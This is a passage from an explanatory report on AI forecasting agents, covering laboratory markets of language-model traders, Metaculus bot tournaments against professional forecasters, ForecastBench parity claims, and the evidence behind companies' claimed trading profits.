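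Agreement among traders is no better a guide than volume. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, show that forecasters can agree because their information is equally old. For example, if a quantity drifts back towards its average and its values on successive days have a correlation of 0.9, a forecaster who checked it today will usually disagree with one who checked it yesterday. If they checked it 10 and 11 days ago instead, their expected squared disagreement is only about an eighth as large, although both are far less certain of the true value. A price that barely moves may therefore reflect old information that nobody has updated.

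Prices can also stay wrong after someone pushes them. According to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) moved the prices of 817 randomly chosen prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. Because the choice was random, differences between markets can't explain the lasting gap. A recent price move may therefore contain no information, and an agent that copies it would repeat the error.

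Racetrack bettors have long tended to overpay for horses that are unlikely to win, a pattern called long-shot bias. Suppose that Kalshi contracts priced at 5 cents paid out only 3% of the time. Buyers would lose 40% of their money on average. Sellers would have to put up 95 cents to earn an average of 2 cents, a return of about 2%, and a fee of 1 cent would halve it. Mispricing that costs buyers this much can persist because sellers earn so little by correcting it.

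An agent that knew about such a bias could correct for it without researching the question, but this would improve its Brier score by only 0.0004. Searching for the remaining error on contracts like this would rarely be profitable. A 1-cent fee also matters more at low prices. To profit from buying at 50 cents, a trader needs the true chance to be above 51%, only one fiftieth higher than the price. At 5 cents, it must be above 6%, one fifth higher.

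### A laboratory market of AI agents

Researchers can't see what each trader knows in a real market, but in a laboratory market they hand out the information themselves. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites Page and Siemroth (2021), who analysed 664 laboratory markets with human traders and found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information. If real markets are similar, a search of public web pages will mostly turn up facts that prices already reflect.

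*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis) describes 4,076 markets in which the traders were language models. In each, three agents took turns trading a contract on whether a company's profits would exceed a threshold. The answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the agents together always had enough information to work it out. They traded under the logarithmic market scoring rule described earlier.

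The four versions of the market differed in how much the agents had to infer from one another's trades. In the first three versions, each agent knew one fact. In the easy version, the contract paid if at least two facts were yes, and all three were yes. The first agent should move the price to 0.75, and the second, seeing that price and knowing its own fact, should move it to 1. In the medium and hard versions, the contract paid only if all three facts were yes. One fact was no in the medium version, so the agent that knew it could determine the answer alone. In the hard version all three were yes, and the last agent had to work this out from the earlier prices.

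In the very hard version, each agent knew two of three facts and was missing a different one. The contract paid only if exactly two facts were yes. All three were yes, so the right price was 0. The first agent sees two yeses, doesn't know the first fact, and sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer that the second and third facts aren't both no, since the first agent would then have set the price at 0. The second agent also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third fact were no, the second agent would have worked out that the second fact was yes and moved the price to 1. The third agent can therefore infer that the third fact is yes and should move the price to 0.

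Economic theory says that rational traders should reach the right price in all four versions. In January 2026, Galanis tested twelve teams built from eight models. The median market gave the correct answer a probability close to 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard version and 0.50 in the very hard one. In April, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets that finished within 0.10 of the right price:

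| Version | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 22% | 17% |

In the very hard version, the stronger models made fewer confident errors but did not find the right answer more often. Across all twelve January teams, 30% of these markets ended within 0.10 of the wrong answer, compared with 10% in April. The share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%. Someone who sees a price of 0.5 can't tell whether the traders lacked information or failed to combine it. These models are several months old, and newer ones may do better.

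Accuracy did not detectably change when Galanis let the agents post public comments, told them to plan ahead, gave them six or nine rounds of trading instead of three, or described what had happened in earlier markets. The starting price mattered only in the very hard version. Theory predicts most of these null results for rational traders, because the price should be right in any case. But in the harder versions the price was often wrong, and more talk and trading did not correct it. Comments may not have helped because agents held information back. Their public comments averaged 40 words, while their private notes averaged 84.

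The test of extra rounds could have missed a moderate benefit, because it could reliably detect only changes of about 2.0 in average log error. That average was 5.2, mostly because of markets where the final forecast put almost all its probability on the wrong answer. However, the median market also showed no benefit.

Agents lost an average of £46 from a starting balance of £1,000, whereas they would have made an average profit of £25 if all of them had traded as theory recommends. Gemini 3 Flash was the only January model to make money. In Galanis's estimates, an agent's profit rose by £14 for each point its model scored on a general ability index, and fell by £11 for each point in the average score of its three-agent team. If one agent alone improved by a point, it would gain about £10 and its two rivals would lose nearly £4 each. If all three improved by a point, each would gain only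 £3. These estimates are rough because only four of the twelve teams mixed different models, but they suggest that about 70% of what an agent gained from a better model came from its rivals.

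## AI forecasters in live tournaments and trading

Live tournaments rule out leakage. They test bots that do different amounts of research against each other and against skilled people. Their drawback is that even the largest have only a few hundred questions, though that is more than the 64 closed markets in the live test by Alur and colleagues.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs a series of bot tournaments called FutureEval. In each one, it ranks the bots on questions that only bots answer and combines the forecasts of the top ten, using the median for yes-or-no questions. That team then meets a team of ten professional forecasters on about 100 other questions. The professionals get three days per question and can discuss it with one another. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that time and can't see the professionals' forecasts. The score on each yes-or-no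 question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

If something happens that the professionals gave 0.60 and the bots 0.50, the bots score −18. These are the averages, from Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
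| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6, implied by p = 0.935 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the gap was about 1%. That improvement is about four times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance.

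The last two results don't prove that the teams are equal. In spring the standard deviation of the score across questions was about 18 points, so a true gap of 1.25 points would need about 850 questions to reach two standard errors. The bots did worse that season on yes-or-no questions, the kind used in prediction markets (−2.51), than on numeric ones (+3.47), although these subsets are small.

Individual professional forecasters still do better than individual bots. They took nine of the top ten places in a combined spring ranking and six of the top ten in summer, including the first four.

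### Ten good bots against all of them

In summer, Wilson also combined the forecasts of all 274 bots. That team scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. Metaculus picks the ten using separate questions, so their lead can't come from lucky answers on the scored questions.

The spring analysis by Metaculus tested teams of many sizes. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. The gain from averaging shrinks quickly, as it does with repeated runs. The median of a large team is also the forecast of a typical bot, and a typical bot is much worse than the best ones.

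### What the best bots do differently

Metaculus asks bot makers how their bots work. Metaculus compared the spring answers with average scores for the roughly 40 bots that had forecast at least 100 questions:

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 makes the final forecast | +0.42 | 0.007 |
| Checks similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |
| Scrapes web pages | +0.33 | 0.032 |
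| Hours spent building it | +0.32 | 0.039 |
| Model calls per question | +0.20 | 0.209 |
| Number of research sources | +0.19 | 0.230 |
| Cost per question | +0.17 | 0.300 |
| Combines several forecasts | −0.19 | 0.236 |

Metaculus tested 33 features, and none of the correlations is significant after correcting for that many tests. The figures for calls, sources and cost all favour more research, but with so few bots, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with anything from about −0.1 to 0.5. The correlation with number of sources fell by more than half from 0.42 in the autumn survey a season earlier, but the autumn figure used total scores, which also reward a bot for answering more questions.

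Combining a bot's own forecasts rarely hurts, so the negative correlation in the last row probably reflects chance or differences between the makers who do it and those who don't. The positive correlations in the table could have the same explanation.

According to its maker, the winning spring bot, GreeneiBot2, runs a news service, two Perplexity research models and GPT-5's search in parallel, and takes screenshots of the pages that will decide each question. Metaculus repeats this description but doesn't attribute the win to any part of it.

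Metaculus's own bots give better evidence, because all 65 use the same basic prompt and most differ only in the model. Eight pairs differed in reasoning effort, and the higher setting won all eight times. Three of the pairs, all using the news service AskNews, appear in the published top 12 or in the text:

| Model | Standard setting | Higher reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.56 | 11.32 |
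| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 | 8.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 8.62 |

These are peer scores, which compare a bot's probability for the outcome with the average of its rivals', on the same logarithmic scale. If effort made no difference and the pairs were independent, higher effort would win all eight one time in 256. But the pairs all answered the same questions, so they aren't independent. For example, if higher effort happened to make every model lean towards "no", it would have helped in all eight pairs, because 67% of that season's yes-or-no questions resolved no.

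Murphy found no difference between medium and high effort with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two results are compatible if raising effort from low or default to moderate produces most of the gain, but nobody has tested that on these questions.

Eleven more bots used the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, including no search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 and AskNews 3.23. AskNews did better than the bot without search, but their confidence intervals overlapped. The overlap is surprising given how much search helped in most of the backtests. Overlapping intervals are a weak test when two bots answer the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might have found a clear gain. DeepSeek-R1 may also have made poor use of what it read.

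### Stronger models or more research

Newer models and better research probably both contributed to the bots' improvement since 2025. Metaculus's best fixed-prompt bot placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that models have become better at using the software that bot makers build around them, which includes their research tools. However, the best fixed-prompt bot in spring 2026 ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-scoring makers who answered the survey used GPT-5.4. Some of the lead that appears to come from better research therefore comes from using a newer model.

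Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If so, everything the specialised systems add improves forecasts about as much as six months of model progress. The estimate is an informed observer's impression, not an experimental result.

Even with perfect records of each bot's spending, we couldn't cleanly divide the credit for better scores between newer models and more research, because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose an old model scores −20 with little research and −17 with a lot, while a new model scores −8 and −1 (invented numbers). Going from the old model with little research to the new model with a lot gains 19 points. Research accounts for 3 of those points if the makers added it before changing models, and 7 if they added it afterwards.

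Another problem with tournaments is that bot makers choose their own research budgets. The questions, bots and professionals also change each season, and the professionals may be using AI. Settling the matter would require running old and new models on the same live questions, each with small and large research budgets. Metaculus's fixed-prompt bots already come close to this design for reasoning effort, but not for research.

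### Parity on ForecastBench

Metaculus compares bots and people on the same questions at the same time. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) who answered its questions in 2024. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 (lower is better).

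The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had likely closed by July 2026. The institute, which runs the benchmark, tested whether the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters and got p = 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites. It breaks each question into sub-questions, searches on them, filters the results and combines several models' forecasts.

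The main weakness, which the institute itself lists, is that the superforecasters haven't forecast since 2024. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate gets less reliable every month. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises two more objections. One is that some questions from prediction sites, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are data questions that reward looking things up. The other is that an AI system may do well by copying the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to doubt the result, but copying would still make it hard to tell what research adds.

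*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports that, over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, frontier models added close to no information to a liquid market's price, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added over ten times as much, but that figure comes from the only human round released. Vaticinus is also a company, and its study covers frontier models rather than systems like Cassi's. If it is right, a model can match superforecasters' Brier scores without having information it could use to trade profitably.

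### Claims of trading profit

Companies that sell AI forecasts say they can trade on them profitably. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another's claim to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio that doesn't depend on the market's direction. Alexander identifies the companies as Preseen and FutureSearch, and believes both claims. But both figures come from people selling a product, and the post includes no account statements.

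If the figures are complete, luck alone is unlikely to explain the first claim. At fair prices, no betting strategy has more than a 1-in-K chance of multiplying a bettor's money by K, because otherwise its expected winnings would be positive. The chance of turning $35 into $2 million is therefore at most 1 in 57,000. Among a million gamblers, as many as 17 might do it by luck, but there are far fewer than a million AI forecasting companies. The greater doubts are whether the founder added money along the way, ran other accounts that failed, or made the money some way other than forecasting, such as trading faster than others.

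The claim is also possible under Kelly's arithmetic. At the 0.5% growth per bet calculated earlier for a 5-point edge at 50 cents, an account would need about 2,200 such bets in a row, or ten a day, to grow from $35 to $2 million. But a bet like that is worth only 18 cents to a $35 account. Alexander paid $8 for one FutureSearch forecast, which took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Research at that price wouldn't pay for itself until the account reached $1,600, even if every question offered such an edge. If the claim is true, either the early research was much cheaper or the early mispricings were much larger. Small accounts can also exploit thin markets that larger ones can't, so the growth rate is weak evidence of what the same agent could earn with $2 million.

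The stock market claim is easier to explain by luck. If we assume that the returns on such a portfolio have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points a year, about one unskilled portfolio in 20 would finish a year at least 25 points ahead. The owners of the other 19 would be less likely to report their results.

Another company, Lightning Rod Labs, published more detail about its model Foresight-32B, which forecast 251 open Polymarket questions on July 25, 2025, without seeing the prices. A month later, the model had a Brier score of 0.199, worse than the market's 0.170. The company still reports a profit under a rule that buys or sells one contract whenever the model's forecast differs from the price by more than the model's calibration error.

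A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit from it. Let m be the price, d the model's forecast minus the price, and y the outcome. Then

model's Brier score − market's Brier score = average of d² − 2 × average of d(y − m)

The last average is a trader's profit per question, before fees, from buying d contracts, or selling them when d is negative. Here the left side is 0.029, so the trader makes money if the model typically disagrees with the price by more than 17 points. In that case, the model's disagreements with the price would be in the right direction on average but too large.

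The profit could still be misleading. If the company measured the calibration error on the same 251 questions, its rule relied on outcomes that nobody would have known when betting. All the forecasts date from one day, so a few events that month could account for much of the result. The company also doesn't mention fees.

To show that profits came from skill rather than luck, a trader would have to publish every trade in every account from a date announced in advance, along with fees, deposits and research costs. At prices near 50 cents, the profit on one contract has a standard deviation of about 50 cents. A trader with an average profit of 5 cents per contract would therefore need about 400 independent bets for that average to be two standard errors above zero, and one with an average of 2 cents would need 2,500. The trader should also publish the forecasts behind the trades, to show that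 the profit came from them.

Preseen's main bot placed second in the spring FutureEval tournament. FutureSearch's bot had an average score good enough for the top five but answered only 51 questions. Preseen also came third, behind two people, in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open competition of about 50 questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes such placings as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. These results are good evidence that the companies forecast well compared with other forecasters, but they don't show that either can beat a market price.

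De Neufville, who works with Preseen, believes AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. On one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs, and on another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. These sources are public, but few rivals would make the effort to read them.

### When many agents do the same research

That advantage lasts only while rivals don't have agents that do the same. Kyle's model of a single auction, described earlier, shows how fast it can disappear. Suppose N traders all learn exactly what the asset is worth and each allows for the others' orders. Each one's average profit is then

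σ_v × σ_u / [√N × (N + 1)]

With σ_v (for the asset's value) at $20 and σ_u (for the noise traders' orders) at 1,000 shares, as before, this gives:

| Informed traders | Average profit each | Average profit in total | Share of their information in the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $4,710 | $9,430 | 67% |
| 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 | 80% |
| 10 | $575 | $5,750 | 91% |
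| 100 | $20 | $1,980 | 99% |

A second trader with the same information reduces the first trader's profit by more than half. If the research costs $500, at most eleven traders can each earn back the cost.

The model assumes that the shared information is correct. If many agents share a mistake, they push the price the wrong way, and anyone who reads the price sees what looks like wide agreement. Wide-searching agents like those Zhang and Stadie tested could all find the same false article and trade on it. An agent with a different source could profit by trading against them.

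Forecasting agents seem to be alike. Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. They may have agreed only because both were right, since a human superforecaster said 5–10%. But there are other signs of similarity. GPT-5.4 is popular among the top bots, and very large teams did poorly, evidently because their members' errors didn't cancel.

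A bot that stays the same can lose ground in tournaments. Wilson and Bash report that an unchanged bot running GPT-4o placed 4th in the first tournament, 17th in the second and 44th in the third. Peer scores sum to zero, so if every maker doubled their bot's research, the forecasts might improve while the average score stayed at zero. Someone who uses the forecasts to make decisions would still benefit, but the makers competing for prizes would have spent more on research without gaining on one another.
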